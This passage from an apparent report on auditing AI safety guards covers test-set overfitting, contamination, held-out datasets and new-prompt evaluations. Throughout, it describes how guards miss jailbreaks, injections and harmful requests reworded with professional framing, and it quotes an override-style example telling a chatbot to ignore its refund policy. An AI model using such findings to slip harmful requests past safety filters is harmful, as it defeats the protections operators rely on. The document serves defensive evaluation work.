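The bound no longer holds if developers use earlier scores to design later classifiers. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no skill at classification. The attacker submits k lists of random labels and sees the score of each. About half score slightly above 50% on these particular test items by luck. The attacker keeps those lists and takes a majority vote on each item, which adds up their small advantages.

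On a test of 1,000 prompts, the combined list would score about 71% after 1,000 submissions but would still be right only half the time on new prompts. Without the vote, the best of the 1,000 random lists would score only about 55%. The attack's error grows in proportion to √(k/n), much faster than the logarithm in the bound for fixed classifiers.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the attack resembles the practice of combining models that have each done well on a test set. Honest developers do this, although they don't submit random labels.

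### Limiting what developers learn from the test

Blum and Hardt propose a scoring rule, the Ladder, that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the previous best. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing from most random lists. They prove that the error of the best reported score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, even if developers react to every score. When they applied a version of the rule to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the ranking hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to remove.

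*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a "reusable holdout". Developers can use the training data freely, but they can consult the test data only through a program that compares a classifier's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program reports only that. If they are far apart, it returns a score with random noise added. The noise follows the rules of differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data, and it keeps any single test example from having much effect on the answers. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the developers do not overfit too often.

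Both methods require someone to keep the test labels secret, but anyone can download a public set of harmful prompts and score a guard on it as often as they like. If every prompt in the set is harmful, the labels can't be kept secret.

### What happened on rebuilt image tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had been reusing for almost ten years. They built a new test set for each from the same image sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran a wide range of published classifiers on the old and new test sets.

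Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The new sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images, so chance could not explain most of this. But the ranking of the classifiers barely changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well. For ImageNet it was

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A classifier that was one point better than another on the old images was about 1.1 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 1.69 points. Later classifiers thus gained more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained less if years of tuning had mostly exploited accidents in the old test sets. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy by about the same number of points.

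### Why a lower score need not mean overfitting

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. Let A be a classifier's true accuracy on the population behind the old test set, and B its true accuracy on the population behind the new one. Then

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score).

The first bracket includes any overfitting to the old test set, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is sampling error in the new test set. Only the first is a reason to distrust how the classifier was developed.

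The second bracket can be large even when a team copies the original procedure carefully. Recht and colleagues asked paid workers to pick out the images that showed a named object, and recorded the share of workers who picked each one. They built three versions of the ImageNet test from the same candidate pool. When they chose the images that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they chose images so that the shares matched those of the original images, it was 11.8 points lower. They had checked all three versions for wrong labels, so the rule for choosing among valid images changed the average by about 14 points.

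Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that even the matching was biased. In their analogy, one pile contains only two-headed coins, another contains only fair ones, and someone flips every coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times and seem to match the two-headed coins, but they won't keep landing heads. Similarly, the candidate images were probably harder on average than ImageNet's, and some matched only because the few workers who saw them happened to recognise them.

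Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, who picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the supposedly matched ones 80.7% of the time. After correcting for this difference, they estimate that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remain unexplained.

An auditor could make the same mistake with a safety test. Suppose three reviewers rate how clearly harmful each candidate prompt is, and the auditor picks new prompts whose ratings match those of the original set. If the candidates are more borderline on average than the original prompts, the new set will be harder than the original despite the matching ratings. The guard's score will fall, and the auditor may wrongly accuse the company of overfitting.

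### Evidence from competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, usually divides each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but see their scores on the private part only at the end. Both parts come from the same population, so a gap between the two scores is better evidence of overfitting than a drop on a rebuilt test set.

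*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little overfitting, even in competitions with as many as 35,000 submissions. Among the top submissions, overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, five had noticeably larger gaps. One had a faulty split, and the other four had test sets that were small or came from very few people. One of those four had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

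Similarity between classifiers may be part of the explanation. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, a pair of them was both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Testing a thousand similar classifiers therefore gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances to overfit the test set. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason: researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

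### Keep the authors' split or draw a new one?

An outside team with the training code and data can retrain the classifier on the original split or a new one. It needs the original split to check the published number. A new split can show whether the result depended on which examples happened to be in the test set.

*We need to talk about standard splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) compares fixed and random splits using programs that label each word in a sentence by part of speech, such as noun or verb. Researchers had long compared such programs on one fixed split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Gorman and Bedrick got six of the programs running and reproduced the published ranking on that split, with a statistically significant gap between each program and the next. They then retrained and tested all six on 20 random splits.

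Four of the five differences between neighboring programs in the ranking were significant on at least 19 of the 20 random splits. The exception was the lead of a Stanford program over one called LAPOS. Stanford scored 97.35% on the standard split and LAPOS scored 97.22%, but the difference was significant on only one random split. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford program was overfitted to the standard split, and they recommend comparing systems on random splits. But Stanford did worse than LAPOS on only two of the 20, so its lead may be real but too small to detect reliably. On a version of the data with more consistent labels, Stanford did worse on 14 of 20.

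Re-splitting can expose adaptive overfitting because it replaces most of the test examples. If the original test set was a tenth of the data, only about a tenth of a new random test set will come from it. Any advantage from tuning to the old examples should mostly disappear.

The new test may also be too easy. Accuracy was slightly higher on Gorman and Bedrick's random splits than on the standard one, probably because sentences from the same article could land in both the training and test sets. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) reply in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that standard and random splits both give scores that are too high. They compared random splits with new samples from similar sources on seven language tasks, and the random splits were too optimistic on all seven.

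One of the seven used a probe that read BERT's activations to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on sentences from a different collection of books. Random splits could also make the worse of two systems look better. Removing one component from a word-labelling program lowered its score on random splits but slightly raised it on new articles.

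Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets. If a team can't get them, they recommend deliberately unequal splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even these splits were easier than the new samples on most of the tasks. Part of the drop reflects a change in the material, since the new samples came from other publications or later dates, but a user would expect the programs to handle that change.

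A random re-split keeps every fault that affects the whole dataset. If annotators mislabelled a type of prompt, the wrong labels will be in both parts of the new split. A shortcut such as image size will also remain, and a dataset that contains only one style of attack will still contain only one. A random re-split can even add a fault if the original split kept related prompts together or divided the data by date.

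Re-splitting is also impossible if the auditor has only the finished guard, because the company would have trained on most of the new test prompts. If the company trained on its own data and used a public set only for testing, there is no split to redraw.

### Are safety tests as well protected as ImageNet?

The image results are reassuring about rankings on large test sets, but most safety tests are much smaller. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined a version of HarmBench with 400 items, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 313 items for StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. The bound for classifiers fixed in advance shows how much test set size matters.

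| Test examples | Margin for one classifier | Margin for a thousand classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 7.7 points | 13.0 points |
| 400 (HarmBench) | 6.8 points | 11.5 points |
| 10,000 (the suggested minimum) | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 50,000 (ImageNet's validation set) | 0.6 points | 1.0 point |

These are cautious limits, not typical errors, and adaptive choice can exceed them.

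Some safety tests also make it hard to tell models apart. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* counted an answer as a pass only if two judges both gave it full marks. Even so, while the average pass rate across models was 67% on HarmBench, it was between 92% and 94% on the other refusal tests in the same collection. When most models score that high, the differences between them are small, so luck can more easily decide which one comes first.

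Guard models may also be at a disadvantage because they usually choose between only two labels. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that the worst-case error from adaptive choice is smaller when there are many classes, as in ImageNet, which has 1,000. But this result concerns deliberate attacks and may matter little in ordinary work. The Kaggle survey included 40 competitions scored by the area under the ROC curve, normally a two-class measure, and they also showed little overfitting.

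### Public prompts in later training data

A second danger is that developers may train later classifiers on the test prompts themselves. The image studies provide much less evidence about this. The classifier in *Baszta* had trained on nearly all of one public test and on 149 of the 1,000 rows in another. The developers removed those 149 rows before testing. They could use only four of the six public benchmarks they audited.

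Other developers may never check for overlap between their training and test data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a rival detector achieved a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, says that popular sets of prompt-injection attacks are almost certainly in the pretraining data of modern detectors. That claim is inferred from how widely the sets circulate, not from a search, and a model that saw a prompt during pretraining may not have learned its label.

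Contamination can distort rankings as well as scores. The ImageNet argument that rankings survive test-set reuse works because the classifiers had broadly similar access to the test images. If one company has trained its guard model on HarmBench and another has not, the first company's model may rank higher without being better.

Re-splitting can't reliably reveal this problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* fine-tuned an open language model, Olmo 3, on copies or rewordings of half the questions in a test. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. An auditor comparing the two halves would have found no difference. On a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies added 11.5 points on the copied half and 6.5 on the other.

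Even when rewordings made up only four in every 10,000 training items, roughly the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not rise, which suggests that the models had learned the style of one test more than a general skill. This evidence is weak for MuSR, because the model scored near chance on the related test. None of the experiments involved harmful prompts, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for a guard.

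Keeping a test set private prevents only one kind of contamination, according to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026). The test items can't enter the training data directly, but the material they were based on still can. For example, an auditor might base private prompts on forum posts that the developer had already used for training. The prompts might also follow a template so common in the training data that a guard classifies them by the pattern rather than by what they request. The paper lists five kinds of contamination, and none of the 41 documents in its audit addressed all five. The coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, so the audit gives only a rough picture of what developers disclose.

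### When an old test can still be used

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks whether anyone can measure a model's performance with test examples that may have been in its training data. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on those examples can do so only when a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up most of what the model will encounter. A transit agency's chatbot, for instance, may get the same question about monthly passes thousands of times. If it has memorised the right answer, it will serve those users well, so including the question in a test does no harm.

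If most inputs are new, a model could memorise every test example and fail on everything else, yet its test outputs would look exactly like those of a good model. Talwar shows that fresh, unlabelled inputs can help, but only for certain kinds of task.

Harmful prompts probably fall between these extremes. An old public test can still show whether a guard blocks known jailbreaks, but attackers can also write prompts that appear in no public collection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones.

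Talwar distinguishes between ranking models and estimating how well one of them will perform. A heavily reused test may still be good enough for ranking. Language models' scores on a widely used set of school mathematics problems, for example, still correlate with their scores on a newly written set. But an operator who has to decide how many staff should review flagged prompts, or estimate how many attacks will get through, needs the rates themselves, and estimating those requires new prompts.

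## What happens when test prompts come from a source the classifier never saw?

A classifier usually does worse, sometimes far worse, on prompts from a new source than on held-out prompts from the sources it was trained on. A random split can't show this because it puts prompts from every source in both the training and test sets.

To measure the drop, a team can hold out a whole dataset at a time. Suppose the hypothetical company trained its guard model on five public datasets, A to E. An auditor with the data and the training code could run a leave-one-dataset-out test as follows:

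1. Train a new guard on B, C, D and E, and choose its settings and threshold without looking at A.
2. Test that guard on A.
3. Put A back, leave out B, and train and test again. Repeat until each dataset has served as the test set once.
4. Compare the results with those of ordinary cross-validation.

Ordinary cross-validation also rotates the test set, but it first shuffles all the prompts and divides them into equal parts, often five, so each part contains prompts from every dataset. Both procedures use the same prompts, labels and training method, so comparing them shows how much the classifier gains from having seen other prompts from the same source.

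The test needs one training run per dataset. That takes minutes for a probe but may cost too much for a large guard model. An auditor who has only the finished guard can't run the test and has to find prompts the company is unlikely to have used instead.

### How far scores fall on unseen datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as an email, that an AI system reads while doing a task. The harmless prompts came from sources such as the Enron email archive and collections of everyday instructions. Fomin merged one small dataset into a similar larger one, which left 17 rounds of testing.

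Each probe applied logistic regression to a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

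In cross-validation, the Llama probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs. On unseen datasets, it did so in 8.8% of pairs. New seeds would not have revealed this gap, because logistic regression hardly depends on the seed and another shuffle would again have put prompts from every dataset in both the training and test data. Six of the datasets come with official test splits, but these would not have revealed it either, since the probe's AUC on them was 0.997.

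Some of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. Fomin computed the 0.912 by pooling the scores of 17 probes, so the calculation often compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another. If one probe gives higher scores in general, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well. The five probes in cross-validation have nearly the same training data, so pooling their scores has little effect.

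Accuracy on single datasets avoids the pooling, and it fell too. On a mixed dataset that goes by its uploader's name, jayavibhav, the Llama probe labelled 94.5% of the official test prompts correctly when the rest of the dataset was in training. When Fomin left the dataset out, accuracy was 69.1%. On another, called SafeGuard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. (The two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples of its prompts.)

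Across the 17 unseen datasets, accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. Results also depended on the language model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Because accuracy varies so much between datasets, the large number of prompts makes the results look more precise than they are. The 95% interval for the 0.912 is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915, but it applies to new prompts from the same 17 datasets. Accuracy on those datasets averages 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Even if they were a random sample of all possible sources, the margin of error for that average would be about 8 points, and accuracy on one more dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 45% upwards.

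A held-out dataset may also be less new than it looks. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so training a probe on one also prepares it for the other. When Fomin left them out one at a time, the Llama probe averaged 71.1% on this category, but when he left out both, it averaged only 44.6%. About 10% of the prompts, all harmless, also had exact copies in another dataset. *Gate AI* points out that holding a dataset out of the classifier's training does not remove it from the data used to pretrain the underlying language model.

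### Learning the dataset instead of the danger

Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. Mosscap, for example, consists of about 10,000 attempts to extract a password, and in Fomin's version every one opens with the same instructions telling the model to keep the password secret. A probe that trains on part of Mosscap could learn that these instructions mean "malicious" without learning anything about extraction attempts. It would do very well on the rest of Mosscap but would also flag harmless questions to any product with similar instructions.

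The Llama probe scored 99.5% on Mosscap's test prompts when its training data included Mosscap and 79.4% when it didn't. We would expect this drop if the probe had learned a shortcut, but it might also occur if the remaining training data contained no password attacks.

Fomin tested whether the activations contain enough information for such shortcuts by training another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The classifier named the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts with these features and 89.1% with the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A probe could therefore use the dataset's identity, but this result doesn't establish whether any probe does. Emails and trivia questions are easy to tell apart, so a language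 model's activations would probably separate them anyway.

Fomin therefore looked at the weights. He trained a probe on the autoencoder's features with all the datasets, then again with each dataset left out, and calculated for each feature

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets).

A feature with a retention near 1 has about the same weight whichever dataset is missing. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out jayavibhav, so its usefulness depended almost entirely on that dataset. He calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the figure for Llama would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

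Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simpler check would have accepted them as genuine warning signs. Some of them may be genuine, because a feature that correctly detects a kind of attack found in only one dataset will also lose its weight when that dataset is missing, and the formula can't distinguish it from a shortcut.

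Removing all 14 features lowered the area under the curve by only 0.1 points because other features replaced them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap. Datasets with a single label can't fully explain the gap either, because it still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

Machine-learning researchers have developed several methods for training classifiers that work across sources. Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

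| Remedy | Change on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
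| Deleting the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The most informative attempt removed 16 directions that carry information about which dataset a prompt came from. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also seems to help detect attacks, so a developer can't delete it without risking worse detection.

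The small gain from adversarial training was not stable across seeds, and Fomin did not search exhaustively for better settings, so these results don't prove that the methods can't work. More varied training data may help more. *GuardNet* reports that adding new sources to the training data raised an early detector's F1 on a held-out dataset from 0.46 to 0.87, without any change to the network.

### New harmless prompts can upset the threshold

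A new source of harmless prompts can raise the false-alarm rate even if the attacks stay the same, because the operator chose the threshold using harmless prompts from another source. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds to flag 5% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, then applied them to harmless prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of these, depending on the language model whose activations it read. They set each threshold with only 200 Dolly prompts, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

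Resetting the threshold with real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to 3–5%. But for one language model, Llama 2, the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher figure had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than the operator intended.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Fomin retrained his probes for each test, which an outside team can't do with a finished guard model. Richard Young's November 2025 study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten finished guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the best guard on the public prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on Young's own prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, and Young describes it as the best at generalising.

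These gaps are hard to compare because the two sets have different proportions of harmful prompts, about 800 of the 1,300 public ones and 135 of the 145 new ones. A guard that labelled every prompt safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31 points even though it treated both sets the same way.

The share of harmful prompts caught is a fairer comparison. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but we can estimate it from his other figures if we assume that each guard was about as accurate on the ten new harmless prompts as on the other harmless ones.

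| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point gap almost disappears. It missed most harmful prompts in both sets, and it scored higher on the public set mainly because that set had more harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is still about 60 points.

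Granite's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate, since a guard that flagged prompts at random would show no gap between the sets. Granite caught about half of the harmful prompts in either set and labelled only 65.7% of the harmless ones correctly. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but an operator would also have to deal with its false alarms.

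The ranking changed as well. Of the nine guards with both figures, Qwen3Guard came first on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also found that the best detector depended on the source of the test prompts, even after averaging over three splits. The stable rankings on rebuilt image tests are therefore a poor guide to how guards will rank on a different kind of prompt.

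### Does the drop point to contamination?

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on some of their prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this.

The 60-point drop is too large to be due to chance. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. Young ran each prompt only once, but at a low temperature, so repeating the runs would probably change the average very little. The margin may be wider, though not wide enough to explain the drop, because 75 of the prompts use either a research or a business setting, and a guard that fails on one such prompt is likely to fail on others like it.

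However, a difference in style could also explain the worse performance on the new prompts. Many of the public prompts ask directly for something harmful, while most of the new ones put the request in a plausible professional or personal context. A guard that had learned to recognise direct requests would do badly on the new prompts even if it had not been trained on any of the public test prompts. The new prompts may also be harder to classify.

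In one case, a known overlap between training and test data had a small measured effect. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its guard's training data overlapped with one category of a public set of attacks. The guard caught 99.6% of that category. Leaving the category out lowered the guard's overall catch rate from 80.6% to 78.4%, and part of this drop came from removing a whole type of attack. This case shows that contamination need not produce a large gap, but we can't infer from it how much Qwen3Guard gained from any overlap.

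An auditor would have to change one thing at a time to separate the causes. Suppose the auditor writes 500 new harmful requests on the same topics and in the same direct style as the public ones, then rewrites each one to give it a professional setting. If a guard catches 91% of the public prompts, 90% of the new direct ones and 30% of the rewritten ones, style explains the drop. With 500 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 6 points.

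If the guard catches only 60% of the new direct requests, either the public prompts were familiar to it or the new ones are harder. The auditor could then test a second guard whose training data can be inspected and contain none of the prompts. If the second guard does equally well on both sets, the sets are probably about equally hard, and familiarity is the more likely explanation for the first guard's drop.

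The developer could test this more directly by retraining without the public test prompts and their close variants. Removing a whole test set would be safer than removing a random half of it, since Olmo 3 also improved on the half it was not trained on.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, came close to separating difficulty from familiarity. They split the same collection of nine datasets in two ways. With a random split, a classifier based on decision trees and word counts caught 95.9% of attacks. When it trained on four of the datasets and they tested it on the other five, it caught 26.0%. Its F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.412. (F1 is a poor measure for the second test, because 97% of the prompts were malicious and flagging everything would have scored 0.985.)

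They also fine-tuned two versions of a small language model, Gemma-2B, and tested both on the five datasets. The version trained only on the other four datasets had an F1 of 0.795, and the version trained on a mixture of all nine had 0.997. The test prompts were therefore not too hard for the model to classify, but the second version may have memorised them, because the mixture probably included many of them. A cleaner experiment would set aside a fifth of each new dataset for testing, remove near-copies of those test prompts from the training data, and compare a classifier trained on the rest of that dataset with one trained on none of it.

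### A perfect score and a score of zero

*GuardNet* seems to offer stronger evidence of memorisation. ProtectAI's rival detector got its perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test of 50 prompts that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, its F1 was zero. The paper concludes that the detector had memorised public attacks and could not generalise.

A language model wrote the 50 prompts and, according to the paper, may have reproduced publicly known attacks. The paper does not trace any of the prompts to ProtectAI's training data, so it is uncertain whether the two overlap.

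The zero also has a simpler explanation than memorisation. ProtectAI built its detector to find prompt injections, while the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are mostly plain requests for harmful content, which the detector was never meant to flag. When Fomin tested the same detector, it flagged none of the plain harmful requests but caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks and all of the password-extraction attempts.

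The GuardNet developers measured an F1 of 0.714 for the rival on the same 200 prompts, in a comparison with their own product. Flagging every prompt would have scored 0.667.

### When the new source defines harm differently

ProtectAI's result of zero illustrates a general objection to tests on unseen datasets: the new source may use a different definition of "harmful". A classifier that correctly applies the definition it learned will then appear to fail. In ordinary cross-validation, the classifier can learn each dataset's definition from the training portion, so some of the gap Fomin measured may come from differences in labeling. The same objection applies to the result from Majhi and colleagues, who trained largely on jailbreaks and tested largely on plain harmful requests.

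BIPIA, one of Fomin's datasets, hides instructions in documents such as emails and tables. Some of these instructions are harmless, such as a request for a book recommendation. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) dropped the harmless ones from a test of three detectors, reasoning that a guard could reasonably let them pass. Fomin does not mention dropping them, so they may account for some of his probe's errors on BIPIA, where its accuracy was 63.1%.

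Several of Young's examples from his new prompts are also debatable. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another tells a company's chatbot to ignore its returns policy and explain how to get a refund. Both appear to count as harmful in the test. Young reports almost perfect agreement between the annotators (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but this shows only that they applied the same definition of harmful, which may differ from the one Qwen3Guard's developers used.

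The definition of "harmful" can change results a great deal. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 model answers graded as harmful under HarmBench, and only three met a stricter standard that required an answer to be of real use to someone trying to cause harm.

For Qwen3Guard, though, labels are unlikely to explain the whole drop. It caught roughly 40 of the 135 new harmful prompts. If a third of the 135 were harmless under its own policy and it passed all of these, it would have caught 40 of 90, or 44%, which is still less than half its 91% rate on the public prompts. For the two rates to match, about 91 of the 135 prompts would have to be harmless under its policy.

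An auditor can check how much the definitions matter by having people relabel a random sample of the guard's apparent mistakes under the policy the guard is meant to enforce, without telling them what the guard decided. If the customer has its own policy, the auditor should use that one too, because a guard that correctly applies its developer's definition can still be the wrong product for a customer who needs refund scams blocked.

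### New sources and adversaries who adapt

HarmBench's prompts were not chosen to defeat Fomin's probes. An adaptive adversary watches how a particular guard responds and adjusts the next attempt. Fomin says that leave-one-dataset-out testing does not measure resistance to such an adversary, and he cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to attackers who submit published jailbreaks without adjusting them to the detector.

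Prompts from a new source stay the same whatever the guard does, so a team can sample them and calculate a catch rate with a margin of error. An adaptive adversary changes its prompts in response to the guard, so there is no fixed population to sample from. The result depends on the testers' skill, what they know about the guard, and how many attempts they make. If they fail to get past it, another group with more time might still succeed.

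A bad result on a new source is more informative about adversaries than a good one. The Llama probe missed 57% of HarmBench prompts, so an adversary could get past it without adapting their requests. A probe that caught 99% of the same prompts could still have a weakness that an adversary would find and use repeatedly.

Young's new prompts fall between the two kinds of test. He acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles he expected to work, but he did not adjust them to each guard's answers. Qwen3Guard's 30% is therefore probably too pessimistic for everyday misuse and may be too optimistic for a determined attacker.

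The two tests also require different ways of checking a repair. If the company retrains its guard on examples from the new source, it can measure the improvement on other prompts from that source. An adversary will respond to the repair by trying something else, so testers have to devise new attacks against the new version. Replaying the attacks that worked on the old version would show only whether the company had fixed those.

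False positives are easier to measure than missed harmful prompts, because few people try to get harmless prompts blocked. A company can label a random sample of its real traffic and estimate the false-positive rate with the usual margin of error, as long as it takes a new sample when its users or product change.

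## How should an independent audit be run and reported?

An auditor with a limited budget should first set aside money to test the finished guard model on new prompts, so that other checks don't use it up. This test is expensive, but it provides the most direct evidence of how the model handles prompts its developer has never seen. The auditor can then start with the cheapest checks, because a failure there may make the later ones unnecessary.

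The steps below are roughly in order of cost, but the order can change because retraining a probe takes minutes and may cost less than having people relabel prompts.

| Step | Fault it can expose | A pass supports the claim that | A pass does not support the claim that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the margin of agreement | A claim too vague to fail | Later results could have counted against the claim | The claim is true |
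| 2. Re-run the code | A mistyped figure or the wrong model version | The released code gives the published number | The number means what the company says |
| 3. Re-implement the scoring and threshold | Bugs, or a threshold that differs from the description | The method as described gives the number | The labels are right |
| 4. Search for duplicates | Test prompts in the training data | Copies of the kind the auditor looked for do not explain the score | The guard never saw paraphrases or trained on the prompts earlier |
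| 5. Repeat the sampling and judging | Unstable answers, judge errors, wrong labels | The score does not depend on one set of answers or one grader | Graders with another policy would agree |
| 6. Retrain with new seeds | A lucky seed or unstable training | The method usually scores about this much on this test | It will score as well on other prompts |
| 7. Hold out whole sources | Shortcuts that work in only one dataset | The method copes with the sources held out | It will cope with the next source |
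| 8. Collect new prompts | Contamination, or tuning to the public test | This guard catches about this share of this kind of prompt | It will stop people who adapt their prompts to it |

An auditor who can only send prompts to the guard is limited to repeating the published test and trying new prompts.

### Auditing the 91% claim

The results in this example are invented. The company reports that its guard catches 910 of 1,000 harmful prompts and flags 10 of 1,000 harmless ones.

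Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down that the claim covers new harmful prompts of the same kind as those in the test and harmless prompts from ordinary customers. The auditor plans to collect 500 harmful prompts and 3,000 harmless ones, and will count 440 to 470 catches as agreement on the harmful prompts and 9 to 51 false alarms as agreement on the harmless ones. These ranges allow for chance in both the old and new samples. The re-run has to come within two prompts of each published count.

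The re-run catches exactly 910 harmful prompts and flags exactly 10 harmless ones. The auditor then writes a new scoring program from the company's description, which says that the threshold came from validation data. This program catches 904 and flags 8. The auditor compares the two programs and finds that the company's code set the threshold on the harmless test prompts. The effect is small, and the auditor keeps the company's threshold for the remaining steps because customers will use it.

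Next, the auditor finds that 120 of the harmful test prompts have copies or near-copies in the training data. The guard catches 118 of these and 792 (90.0%) of the other 880.

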